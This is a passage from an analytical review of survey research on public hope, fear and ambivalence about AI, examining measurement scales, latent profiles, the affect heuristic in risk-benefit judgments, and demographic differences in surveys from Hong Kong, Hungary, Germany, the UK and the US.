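Different statistical measures can favor different numbers of groups. In a study of 590 nurses, *Latent Profiles of Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence Applications* reports that the BIC, where lower is better, kept falling as groups were added, from 26,452 for one group to 19,631 for three and 18,731 for five. One significance test showed no clear gain from adding a third group (p = 0.113), while another showed a clear gain from every added group. The researchers chose three, partly because this gave them a sizeable middle group.

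If attitudes varied smoothly and there were no distinct groups, we would expect BIC to keep falling as groups are added, because each added group lets the model fit a smooth curve more closely. Finding low, medium and high groups is therefore weak evidence that people come in three types. Groups are more informative when they don't line up from low to high, for example if one is high on both hope and fear.

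### The groups in Hong Kong and Hungary

Shum and Lau's latent profile analysis produced three groups. Enthusiasts, 18.4% of the sample, scored high on promises and power and low on perils. Sceptics, 12.3%, showed the reverse pattern. The remaining 69.3%, whom the researchers call indecisive, scored moderately on all three factors.

These groups run from favourable to unfavourable, and their members' characteristics follow the same order. Enthusiasts were more likely to be men, had higher socio-economic status and better self-rated health, were more skilled with mobile devices, and were more optimistic and less insecure about technology. The indecisive came next and the sceptics last. No group was high on both promises and perils, so although the GAAIS gave three factors, the profiles seem to differ mostly along a single dimension.

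Shum and Lau nevertheless conclude that most middle-aged and older adults in Hong Kong are ambivalent about AI. Moderate scores don't show that, because the group could include many people like Tom.

Two Hungarian surveys by the same pair of researchers also used the GAAIS, with seven answer options.

| Survey | Favourable group (%) | Middle or mixed group (%) | Unfavourable group (%) | How the researchers formed the groups |
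|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, June 2023 | 18.4 | 69.3 | 12.3 | Latent profile analysis |
| One Hungarian county, October–November 2023 | 45.4 | 35.2 | 19.4 | Cluster analysis, which sorts people by how similar their scores are |
| Hungary, September–November 2024 | 28 | 66 | 6 | A cut at the midpoint of each subscale |

The county survey, by Molnár and Horváth, covered 520 people. With the reverse scoring of the negative items undone, so that higher scores mean more fear, sceptics averaged 2.1 for hope and 6.0 for fear, neutrals 4.0 and 4.9, and believers 5.4 and 3.3. These groups also run in a line from low hope and high fear to high hope and low fear. This was almost inevitable because hope and fear correlated at −0.735, far closer to −1 than in any other GAAIS sample described so far. On average, believers were younger than sceptics, more open to new experiences and more interested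 in technology.

Horváth and Molnár (2026), in *AI-related attitude segments in Hungary*, used a simpler rule for the later survey of 415 people. They reverse-scored the negative items and split each subscale at 4. They classed people on the favourable side of both subscales as positive, those on the unfavourable side of both as negative, and everyone else as ambivalent.

Under this rule, people with high hope and high fear count as ambivalent, but so do people with low hope and low fear, because both groups have one favourable and one unfavourable score. The rule also doesn't account for strength, so a person who scores 4.1 for both hope and fear counts as no less ambivalent than one who scores 7 for both.

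The published averages allow a rough estimate of how many people in the ambivalent segment were high on both hope and fear, and how many were low on both. Hope averaged 4.86 with a standard deviation of 1.14, so about 77% of people would have scored 4 or more if the scores followed a bell curve. Subtracting the 28% of the sample in the positive segment leaves about 49% with high hope and high fear. The other 17% of the sample in the ambivalent segment were low on both, so about a quarter of that segment was closer to indifferent than torn.

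By the same estimate, 49 of the 77 hopeful people (64%) were fearful, compared with 6 of the 23 others (26%). Hopeful people were more fearful than others in this survey but much less fearful than others in the county survey. The difference between the two surveys is too large to be due to chance. Both used quota samples of people who answered online, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how many Hungarians are ambivalent.

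Horváth and Molnár also asked about personal values. The ambivalent segment stood out most for valuing conformity, rating it 4.06 out of 6, compared with 2.89 in the positive segment and 3.00 in the negative one. A general habit of giving high ratings cannot fully explain this, because the ambivalent segment rated pleasure and novelty lower than the positive segment did.

Some studies of students have found groups that can't be ordered simply from positive to negative. *Beyond Positive or Negative* describes four profiles among first-year business students. One scored high on everything, including AI's capability and the threat it posed, and another scored low on everything. Both profiles could come from a habit of agreeing or disagreeing with statements. But the students who scored high on everything later reported career prospects as good as those of students who saw little threat, so seeing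 AI as a threat did not go with pessimism about their own careers.

*Heterogeneity in AI attitudes, anxiety, and acceptance among psychology students* reports that 37.3% of the psychology students and trainee therapists surveyed gave moderate answers throughout, while 8.8% recognised AI's potential and also worried about its risks. If that ratio were typical, most people in the middle of a scale would not be strongly ambivalent. But the sample is narrow, and another 41.9% gave mixed answers that were mostly low to moderate.

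### Measuring ambivalence in one person

Researchers can also calculate ambivalence from a person's two scores. The standard index, often called the Griffin formula, is (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, where P is the strength of the person's positive beliefs and N the strength of their negative ones. It subtracts the gap between the two scores from their average, because a person whose beliefs are strong on one side and weak on the other has little reason to feel torn.

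The table applies the index to three people and to Tom on a five-point scale. The last column gives the single score each would get if the researcher reversed the fear score and averaged it with the hope score.

| Person | P | N | Average of P and N | Gap | Ambivalence index | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hope and strong fear | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Strong hope and little fear | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
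| Little hope and little fear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Tom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The single score is 3 for everyone except the enthusiast, while the index gives each of the four a different value. The index depends mostly on the weaker of the two beliefs, because its formula simplifies to (3 × the weaker score − the stronger score) ÷ 2. Raising the weaker score by one point adds 1.5 to the index, and raising the stronger score by one point subtracts 0.5.

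Tom has no real opinion, yet his index of 3 is higher than the index of 2 for someone with a hope score of 5 and a fear score of 3. The formula treats a 3 as a belief of medium strength, but on an agree–disagree scale a 3 means "neither". The formula works better with answers that run from "no benefit at all" to "a very large benefit". Acquiescence also inflates the index, because someone who marks every answer one point too high raises both scores and the index by one.

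### What a middling answer can hide

Ruth, Tom and the person who scores 1 and 1 all get the same middling score on a single scale. Ruth is ambivalent, Tom doesn't know enough to have a view, and the third person is indifferent because they have concluded that AI will do little good or harm. All three could give Pew's "equally concerned and excited" answer, but they would probably respond differently if offered an AI tool.

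Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, compared attitudes toward robots and staplers. In a pilot study, 39 students and other adults rated the word "robot" at 4.03 on a scale from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive), and "stapler" at 4.10. In the main experiment, 45 people, mostly students, again rated the two about equally on such a scale, but they reported feeling far more torn and more agitated about robots. The sample was small and the topic was robots, but a scale from negative to positive would also fail to separate mixed feelings from indifference in questions about AI.

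Not knowing is harder to detect because many people without an opinion still choose an answer. Bhaduri (2025), in *Are individuals who are positive about artificial intelligence also more unsure?*, tried to estimate it from a Gallup survey of 5,835 US adults from 29 April to 6 May 2024. Respondents rated their concern about several uses of AI, from "extremely" to "not concerned at all". Bhaduri's model treats the answers as a mixture of real feeling and random choice among the four options.

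In the model, random choice makes up 32% of the mixture for AI that creates art. Feeling alone would divide the answers 42%, 42%, 14% and 2%, from most to least concerned, while random choice would put 25% on each option. Combining them gives 36%, 37%, 18% and 9%. The random share is only about 2% for financial advice, 5% for medical advice and hiring, and 12–13% for homework and driving.

For most of these uses, people who were surer were also more negative. The exception was medical advice, where surer people were more positive.

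The evidence for this is indirect. Bhaduri did not ask people how sure they were, and the model infers randomness from answers that are more spread out than it predicts. A real minority who don't mind AI art would produce the same spread. Each person also answered each question only once, so estimating one person's uncertainty relies on the answers of people with similar characteristics.

Even a good measure of uncertainty would not distinguish Ruth from Tom. *Individual differences in feelings of certainty surrounding mixed emotions* found that, in 311 people's ratings of their feelings, strong positive or strong negative feelings went with more certainty and mixed feelings with less. People may therefore be unsure about AI because they have few feelings about it or because their feelings conflict. To tell the two apart, researchers need separate questions about benefits and harms, a "don't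 know" option, and a direct question about whether people feel torn.

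## Do people who see more benefit in an AI application see less risk?

Ruth might score high on both hope and fear because she sees good and harm in the same uses of AI. Or she might like some uses, such as lessons paced to each child, and dislike others, such as software that monitors her at work. In the second case, she could judge each use on a single scale from good to bad, and her general scores would both be high only because they combine her views of different uses. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask people to rate the benefit and the risk of particular applications.

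Psychologists studied this question for other technologies long before they studied it for AI. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people tend to see little benefit in activities they judge risky, and little risk in activities they judge beneficial. People typically rate smoking and food additives as risky and not very useful, and vaccines and X-rays as useful and not very risky.

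Actual risks and benefits probably rise together. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that a very useful activity may be safe or dangerous, but society tends to ban activities that are dangerous and useless. Among those that remain, the riskier ones should on average be more useful.

### One feeling behind both judgments

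Finucane and colleagues propose that people base their judgments of an activity's benefits and risks on their general feeling about it. Someone who likes mobile phones will rate their benefits high and their risks low, without working out either. They call this shortcut the affect heuristic, since psychologists use "affect" to mean a feeling that something is good or bad.

If a single feeling produces people's answers about both benefit and risk, their hopes and fears about AI are not separate beliefs. Asking about each would then measure the same thing twice, and any gap between the two scores would be mostly noise.

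An alternative explanation does not involve feelings. People asked about benefit may report the benefit minus the risk. Some of Pew's respondents seemed to do this when they explained a low rating of AI's benefits by naming its harms. Ratings would then be inversely related even if people held separate beliefs about benefit and risk, because each answer would combine the two.

### Across applications or across people

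"Risk and benefit are inversely related" can mean several things. Here are invented ratings from Ruth, Leila and Sam on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). Each cell gives benefit, then risk.

| | Cancer scans | Care robots | Driverless cars | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Leila | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Sam | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
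| Application's average | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | |

Benefit falls as risk rises along the bottom row, so the correlation across applications is −1. The correlation across people is +1, because benefit and risk rise together down the last column. All three people agree that cancer scans are the best of the three uses and driverless cars the worst, but Ruth expects both more benefit and more risk from AI than Sam does.

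The two-dimensional view is a claim about people, so the correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk across people is the one that tests it. A correlation across applications may show only that people agree on which uses are good.

Finucane and colleagues calculated both kinds in an experiment with 54 psychology students in Australia. The students rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, such as cars, pesticides and surfing. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had as long as they liked. Hurrying people should weaken the inverse relation if they reach a net judgment by weighing pros and cons, which takes time, and strengthen it if they rely on a quick feeling.

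| Correlation between risk and benefit | Time limit | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Across activities, using average ratings | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Across activities, within one person (average) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people, for one activity (average) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The first two rows leave out cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings would dominate the result.

Every correlation was stronger under time pressure, as the feeling-based explanation predicts. The evidence is modest because the sample was small and the difference in the second row fell just short of statistical significance. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people information meant to make something like nuclear power seem more or less attractive, and judgments of both its risks and its benefits changed. Under the proposed explanation, which Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) describe in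 *Risky therefore not beneficial*, people who learn that a technology is more useful feel better about it and then judge it safer.

The last row of the table also supports the two-dimensional view. Without a time limit, students who saw more benefit in an activity saw only slightly less risk in it (−0.12). This relation was much weaker than among the hurried students, although the students without a limit took only about one second longer per rating (about 5.5 seconds versus 4.4). People may be able to judge benefit and risk separately when they have time to think, and a survey that rushes them may make the two look more like opposites than they are.

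### Seventy-one statements about AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, applied this approach to AI in Germany. They recruited an online sample that resembled the population in age, gender, education and region, and kept 1,100 adults after excluding those who did not finish, failed an attention check or rushed. They published the results in December 2024 but do not give the survey dates.

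Each participant rated 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71, all beginning "In 10 years, AI…". They rated how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be overall, which the researchers call its value. Each scale had six points and no midpoint, and the researchers converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100. They also asked about harm to society but dropped that rating because it correlated at 0.93 with personal risk.

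| Rating | Average | Highest two statements | Lowest two statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 13 | Drives cars independently (69), is misused by criminals (68) | Helps us to have better relationships (−46), is a family member (−43) |
| Risk | 35 | Is misused by criminals (68), supervises our private life (67) | Is humorous (−23), creates valuable works of art (−11) |
| Benefit | −5 | Carries out medical diagnoses (32), promotes innovation (32) | Decides about our death (−43), creates valuable works of art (−38) |
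| Value | −20 | Improves our health (24), serves as a conversation partner in elderly care (18) | Is misused by criminals (−66), decides about our death (−51) |

Likelihood had almost no relation to value across the statements (0.05), so people did not simply expect what they wanted.

Statements with higher average benefit tended to have lower average risk, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 statements. On the 200-point scale, the best prediction of a statement's average value is 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit. This formula accounts for 96% of the variation in value between statements. For example, "AI destroys many jobs" had a risk of 48.7 and a benefit of −13.6, so its predicted value is −32.8, close to the actual average of −33.5. A point of benefit counted for about 1.4 times as much as a point of risk, but most statements still had negative average values because people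 rated the risks so high.

A different list of statements could give a different correlation. Many of the 71 statements describe outcomes rather than applications, and some are good or bad by definition. Few people will see much benefit in AI being misused by criminals or destroying humanity, whatever they think of the technology. Including such statements pushes the correlation across statements towards −1. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of topics may have biased the results.

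This problem affects the correlation across people less. The researchers averaged each person's risk ratings and benefit ratings over the 15 statements, and the two averages correlated at −0.64, so one accounts for 41% of the variation in the other. This fits the one-dimensional view better than the results of the GAAIS or the AIAI, where the comparable correlations were mostly between −0.3 and −0.6 even after correction for random error.

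Some of this strength may come from the method. Participants gave 75 ratings and answered questions about themselves in a median of 9.8 minutes, which is less than eight seconds per rating. That pace favors quick feelings over careful thought. Participants also rated the risk and benefit of each statement together, whereas Finucane's students rated every activity for one before rating any for the other.

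Careless answering could have pushed the correlation either way. The 2024 paper describes the benefit scale as running from useful to useless, but a later paper on the same survey describes it as running from useless to useful. Someone who always ticked the right-hand end would rate everything as risky and useless in the first layout, and as risky and useful in the second.

### Experts and the public

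For the later paper, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave the same 71 statements to 119 academics who work on AI, whom they found through their own contacts and researchers' published email addresses. Seventy-seven of the academics were in Germany and 93 were men. The academics' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 in the public sample.

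| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Value | −4 | −20 |

The experts expected more from AI and saw more benefit and less risk in it, but they were still slightly negative overall. The next table gives their ratings of the statements closest to Ruth's hopes and fears. It also includes driverless cars, because the two groups differed so much on them.

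| In 10 years, AI… | Public: risk | Public: benefit | Experts: risk | Experts: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches students | 27 | 9 | 4 | 40 |
| Improves our health | 5 | 31 | −19 | 61 |
| Destroys many jobs | 49 | −14 | 46 | 13 |
| Supervises our private life | 67 | −28 | 65 | −4 |
| Leads to personal loneliness | 40 | −30 | 18 | −40 |
| Drives cars independently | 36 | 22 | −11 | 55 |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public about teaching and health, but saw about as much risk in job losses and surveillance. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, compared with about 230 members of the public, so an expert figure could easily be off by 20 points.

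Statements that were rated riskier also tended to be rated less beneficial, and this correlation was almost the same for experts (−0.53) and the public (−0.52). People who saw more risk also tended to see less benefit, but this correlation was weaker among experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64). The gap is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for experts (−0.45 to −0.12) excludes the public's figure. Experts who see AI as riskier than their peers do are therefore only a little less likely to see it as useful.

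Experts may judge each use on what they know about it and rely less on a general feeling. Their views may also be more alike than the public's, which would weaken the correlation.

Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does when they judge value. That holds across people, where the weight of risk was −0.20 for experts and −0.36 for the public. Across scenarios, though, the weights were nearly the same (−0.48 and −0.50), so experts marked down riskier scenarios about as much as the public did.

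The value ratings allow a rough test of whether one feeling produces both the risk and benefit judgments. If the value rating measures that feeling, and nothing else links risk to benefit, the correlation between risk and benefit should equal the correlation between risk and value multiplied by the correlation between benefit and value.

| | Public, across people | Experts, across people | Public, across statements | Experts, across statements |
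|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with value | −0.75 | −0.42 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Benefit with value | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Risk with benefit, if one feeling explains both | −0.65 | −0.30 | −0.72 | −0.68 |
| Risk with benefit, observed | −0.64 | −0.30 | −0.52 | −0.53 |

If a single feeling about AI shaped people's ratings of both its risks and its benefits, the correlation between those ratings across people would be almost exactly the one observed in both groups. People who see the same overall value in AI rate its benefits the same on average, even if they differ in how much risk they see. This is the best evidence for the affect heuristic in these surveys, but it does not show that the feeling came first. People who formed separate beliefs about risk and benefit, then weighed them to reach an overall value, could produce the same correlations among the three ratings.

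A single overall feeling about each scenario does not explain the ratings across statements, because it implies a correlation of about −0.7 between perceived risk and benefit, and the observed correlation is about −0.5. Measurement error in the value ratings cannot explain this gap, since it would make the observed correlation stronger than the implied one. When two scenarios have the same overall value, the riskier one tends to be rated more useful. People can evidently see both a large upside and a large downside in the same scenario, even if those who like AI in general tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low.

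### Grouping applications by risk and value

Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), an Italian team, found a similar correlation across applications using a list of real products and services. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, they first asked 291 people, mostly young Europeans, about AI in general. Three questions on its risk to society and three on its value to society formed two factors, and the two scores correlated at −0.31.

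The researchers chose 25 applications, most of which a separate group of Italian students knew to be AI, and asked each of 399 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom to rate about half of them. Applications rated as more valuable tended to be rated as less risky (r = −0.57 across applications). A cluster analysis sorted the applications into six groups.

Gabbiadini and colleagues seem to have swapped the labels for risk and value in these groups' scores. Averaged over all 25 applications, the group scores are 3.00 for value and 2.79 for risk, but the paper's table of participants' averages gives 2.78 for value and 2.99 for risk. In the published account of the groups, political propaganda chatbots are the most valuable application and among the least risky, while automatic translation is risky and not very valuable. Gabbiadini and colleagues suggest that people may see propaganda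 chatbots as a source of information, but a swap is more likely. The table below therefore switches the labels of the group scores, which run from 1 to 5.

| Group | Risk | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Political propaganda chatbots | 3.90 | 1.67 |
| Targeted advertising, user profiling, face recognition, recruitment and five others | 3.38 | 2.27 |
| Self-driving cars, voice assistants, grading of students and four others | 3.07 | 2.86 |
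| Assisted surgery, medical diagnosis, drug combination | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| Translation, speech-to-text, traffic management, airfare prediction | 2.35 | 3.45 |
| Chess programs | 1.60 | 2.16 |

People generally see riskier groups of AI applications as less valuable, with two exceptions. They see medical uses as both more valuable and riskier than translation, and chess programs as low in both risk and value. The correlation between risk and value is −0.57, and switching the two labels would not change it.

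The correlation across people is less clear. According to the text, participants who saw more risk saw less value, but the correlation in the table is positive (0.198). If the table is right, these results are a real example of the pattern in Ruth, Leila and Sam's ratings, where the correlation is negative across applications and positive across people. If the table is missing a minus sign, the correlation is still weak, with one score accounting for only 4% of the variation in the other, and much weaker than the −0.64 among the German public.

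### Benefit and concern in the UK

The best evidence on how many people see both benefit and risk in the same AI application comes from two British surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, which both research data and AI. The first covered over 4,000 adults in November 2022, and the two institutes reported it in *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). The second covered another 3,513 adults from 25 October to 24 November 2024, and the Ada Lovelace Institute published the results under the same title in 2025. Respondents said how beneficial they thought each of eight uses would be and, separately, how concerned they were about it.

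The table shows six of the eight uses. The first two columns combine "very" and "fairly" answers. The last column gives the smallest possible share of people who both called the use beneficial and were concerned about it. For example, 91% and 39% add up to 130%, so at least 30% of people must have given both answers about police facial recognition.

| Use, October–November 2024 | Beneficial (%) | Concerned (%) | Both, at least (%) |
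|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91 | 39 | 30 |
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 63 | 47 | 10 |
| Robotic care assistants | 55 | 58 | 13 |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47 | 59 | 6 |
| Driverless cars | 45 | 75 | 20 |
| Mental health chatbots | 36 | 63 | 0 |

Across the six uses, those that more people called beneficial generally worried fewer people (a correlation of −0.85). Yet for five of the six, some people must have both called the use beneficial and been concerned about it. The clearest example is robotic care assistants, which a majority called beneficial and a majority were concerned about. The share who gave both answers could be far above the minimum implied by these percentages, and as high as 55% for robotic care assistants.

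Some of these people may not be very torn, because someone with mild views overall could choose both "fairly beneficial" and "fairly concerned". But the reasons people chose from lists show that many see distinct benefits and harms in the same use. For AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan, 85% chose earlier detection as a benefit and 64% chose overreliance on the technology as a concern, so at least 49% chose both. For robotic care assistants, 48% thought the robots would make caregiving faster and easier, and 82% were concerned that people would miss out on human contact, which is close to Ruth's fear about bonds between people.

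Changes since the first survey are also evidence against the idea that a single feeling shapes people's views of both benefit and risk, since perceived benefit should then have fallen as concern rose. Concern rose for all six uses covered by both surveys, while the share of people who saw benefits stayed about the same. For welfare assessment, concern rose from 44% to 59%. For police facial recognition, concern rose and perceived benefit also rose slightly. The comparison is rough because the two surveys questioned different people and the first did not cover Northern Ireland.

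The researchers subtracted each person's concern score from their benefit score to get a net benefit between −3 and +3. This score hides changes when benefit and concern rise or fall together. Police facial recognition fell only from 1.23 to 1.17, which could mean that hardly anyone had changed their mind. Care robots averaged −0.07, which could describe a public that is torn or indifferent.

In *BSA 42* (2025), Sippy, Margetts and colleagues compared the 2024 answers by political outlook and found that perceived benefit and concern did not move together there either. Among the most left-wing third of respondents, 36% saw mental health chatbots as beneficial, about the same as the 35% among the most right-wing third, but 68% of the left-wing group were concerned about them, compared with 59% of the right-wing group.

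## Do the same people and traits explain both hope and fear?

In Britain, political outlook was linked to concern about mental health chatbots but hardly to their perceived benefit. Researchers can use many such traits to test whether hope and fear are separate. If the two were opposite ends of a single scale, each trait would be linked to both equally strongly, in opposite directions. Unequal links are evidence for two scales, as long as the difference is too big to be chance.

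### Age

Age, taken alone, seems to fit a single scale running from hope to fear. Among the 604 US adults who answered the AIAI in January 2024, Krägeloh and colleagues found that age correlated at −0.20 with positive attitudes and +0.20 with negative ones. Older people tended to be less hopeful and more fearful, but age accounted for only 4% of the variation in each score.

That pattern has not lasted. The table, based on figures from McClain and Park, shows how age groups have answered Pew's question about whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

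| Survey | More concerned, 18–29 (%) | 30–49 (%) | 50–64 (%) | 65+ (%) | More excited, 18–29 (%) | 65+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 25 | 11 |
| December 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 19 | 10 |
| July–August 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 17 | 4 |
| August 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 19 | 4 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 14 | 4 |
| June 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 11 | 4 |

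Krägeloh and colleagues collected their data between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, when adults aged 65 and over were about 20 points more likely than adults under 30 to be mainly concerned. By June 2026 the gap was 4 points, which could be due to chance. AIAI scores might correlate much less with age today.

Whether younger or older adults are more worried also depends on the harm. In June 2025, adults under 30 were less likely than the oldest group to be mainly concerned about AI. But Pew Research Center's *Views of AI's impact on society and human abilities*, which covers the same survey, reports that 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, against 42% of those aged 65 and over. The figures for forming meaningful relationships were 58% and 40%. Older adults were more often unsure, which probably explains part of both gaps. Only two of the AIAI's eight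 negative items are about human contact or forgetting what it is like to be human, while others cover privacy, cyberattacks and misinformation. A fear subscale made from Pew's questions about human abilities might have correlated with age in the opposite direction.

In February 2026, age seemed to be related to fear but not to hope. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI's effect on society to be negative, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over, while 14% and 15% expected it to be positive. But 21% of the older group were unsure, compared with 8% of the younger group. Excluding people who were unsure, 52% of the younger group and 44% of the older group were negative, and 15% and 19% were positive. The younger group was then more negative and slightly less positive, which is closer to what we would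 expect if hope and fear were opposite ends of a single scale.

The asymmetry is clearer in people's accounts of their own chatbot use, where younger and older users report similar benefits to their creativity but very different harms. About 38% of users under 30 and 43% of users aged 65 and over say that chatbots help their creativity, while about 30% of the younger users and 9% of the older ones say that chatbots hurt it. These figures are the published shares divided by the share of each age group who use chatbots.

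Some evidence points in the opposite direction from the AIAI. *Factors Shaping Perceptions of AI Tools* (Katz, Abdelgawad and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 500 US adults through Prolific about generative AI at work. Older people were in some cases more likely to agree strongly with statements about benefits, and somewhat less likely to agree with statements about risks. Older people who take surveys on Prolific may be unusually comfortable with technology, and the questions were about work, where many of the oldest have less to lose.

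### Ageing, generation and familiarity

A one-off survey cannot separate the effects of age from those of generation, because everyone who was 25 in 2026 was born in about 2001. If younger adults are more worried, they may become less so with age, or their generation may stay worried for life.

Repeated surveys can rule out some explanations for changes in concern about AI. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Ageing alone cannot explain the rise, because the group always covers the same ages. The arrival of new birth years cannot explain most of it either. Over that period, roughly five of the group's 12 birth years grew out of it and five younger ones replaced them. If concern had stayed at 31% among the seven that remained, it would have had to be 89% among the newcomers to bring the total to 55%. Many young adults must therefore have changed their minds.

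Familiarity with AI does not explain concern well by itself. Young adults know chatbots best. In February 2026, 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about them, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over. But between August 2024 and February 2026, chatbot use rose in every age group, by 11 points among adults under 30 and 17 points among those aged 50 to 64 (Pew changed its question slightly in between). From August 2024 to June 2026, concern rose by 16 points in the younger group and fell by 9 points in the older one. If familiarity simply made people more or less afraid, concern should have moved in the same direction in both groups.

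Worry about jobs may be part of the answer. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 rose only from 69% to 72%. Yam and colleagues also found that young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so it could follow some of the same people to see whose hopes fell and whose fears rose, but its published figures compare age groups instead.

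### Education and ethnicity

Krägeloh and colleagues found that more educated people scored higher on the AIAI's positive subscale but not lower on its negative one. White participants scored higher than Black participants on the negative subscale, but ethnic groups did not differ significantly on the positive one. These results are not enough to conclude that education affects only hope and ethnicity only fear.

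That conclusion does not follow from the significance tests alone. When a result is not significant, the data are compatible with no link, but a link may still exist. Two links of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold by chance. To show that a trait relates differently to hope and fear, researchers have to test the difference between the two links, but Krägeloh and colleagues analysed each subscale separately.

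The published statistics allow a rough version of the missing test. On the positive subscale, which runs from 8 to 40, people with a high school education or less averaged 20.5, those with an undergraduate degree 22.8 and those with a postgraduate degree 26.1. The most and least educated groups differ by 0.63 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical distance of a person's score from the average.

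The paper does not report average fear for each of the three education groups, but it reports an F statistic of 0.30. F compares the differences between groups with the differences within them, and it is around 1 when groups do not really differ. An F of 0.30 means that the most and least educated groups differed in fear by at most about 0.09 standard deviations. Education was therefore linked more strongly to hope than to lack of fear, by at least 0.54 standard deviations. That gap is about four times its standard error (the amount it would typically vary by chance), and researchers usually require about two.

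A one-dimensional explanation is still possible but unlikely. Postgraduates would have to be both more favourable to AI and more likely to agree with any statement. If each tendency were worth about 0.3 standard deviations, the two would add up on the positive subscale and cancel out on the negative one. However, survey researchers usually expect less educated people to be more likely to agree.

Education was not linked with hope in every sample. In their July 2021 survey of 300 UK adults, Schepman and Rodway found that education predicted neither subscale of the GAAIS. But they controlled for computer expertise, which may have absorbed part of education's effect, and about 60% of participants had a degree. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 85% of Americans with a postgraduate degree wanted AI to have some role in developing new medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school education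 or less. Majorities at every level of education wanted AI to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

By the same test, ethnicity is not clearly linked more strongly to fear than to hope. White participants averaged 26.8 on the negative subscale and Black participants 23.4, a gap of 0.39 standard deviations. The link between ethnicity and hope narrowly missed significance (F = 2.55, p ≈ 0.08), and the gap in hope between White and Black participants could be as large as 0.22 standard deviations. If White participants were less hopeful by that much, the two links would differ by only 0.17 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

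Krägeloh and colleagues also checked that their items worked the same way across ages, genders, education levels and regions. They dropped one item because younger people agreed with it more readily than older people who were equally hopeful overall. They did not check ethnicity, so the gap in fear could partly reflect how different ethnic groups read the items.

Pew's results show a similar pattern, though. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports these answers from February 2026.

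| Expected effect of AI on society | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Equally both (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White adults | 43 | 15 | 30 | 12 |
| Hispanic adults | 36 | 18 | 29 | 18 |
| Black adults | 35 | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Asian adults | 24 | 30 | 38 | 8 |

Black and White adults were equally likely to expect a positive effect, but White adults were 8 points more likely to expect a negative one. Pew Research Center (2026) gives margins of error of 1.9 points for White adults and 4.9 for Black adults, so the margin on the difference is about 5 points. Without the people who were unsure, the gap shrinks to 6 points, about the same as its margin. Two surveys with different questions and samples therefore suggest that ethnicity is related to fear but not to hope, though neither is strong evidence of this.

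Asian adults were 15 percentage points more likely than White adults to answer positively and 19 points less likely to answer negatively, as we would expect if hope and fear were opposite ends of one scale. They remained the most optimistic group after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education. The sample included only Asian adults who speak English.

### Gender

Findings on gender are mixed. Krägeloh and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women on either subscale. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 22% of men and 11% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 36% of men and 43% of women expected a negative one. When asked about AI's effect on themselves, men and women differed by 12 points in positive answers and 6 points in negative ones. In the Hong Kong study, men were also more often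 enthusiasts.

The gender gaps in Pew's data are wider for hope than for fear, but this does not show that gender is mainly related to hope. Each person gave one answer about society, so nobody could answer both positively and negatively. If women's views were less spread out than men's on a single scale, fewer women would give either extreme answer. That would widen the gap in positive answers and narrow the gap in negative ones.

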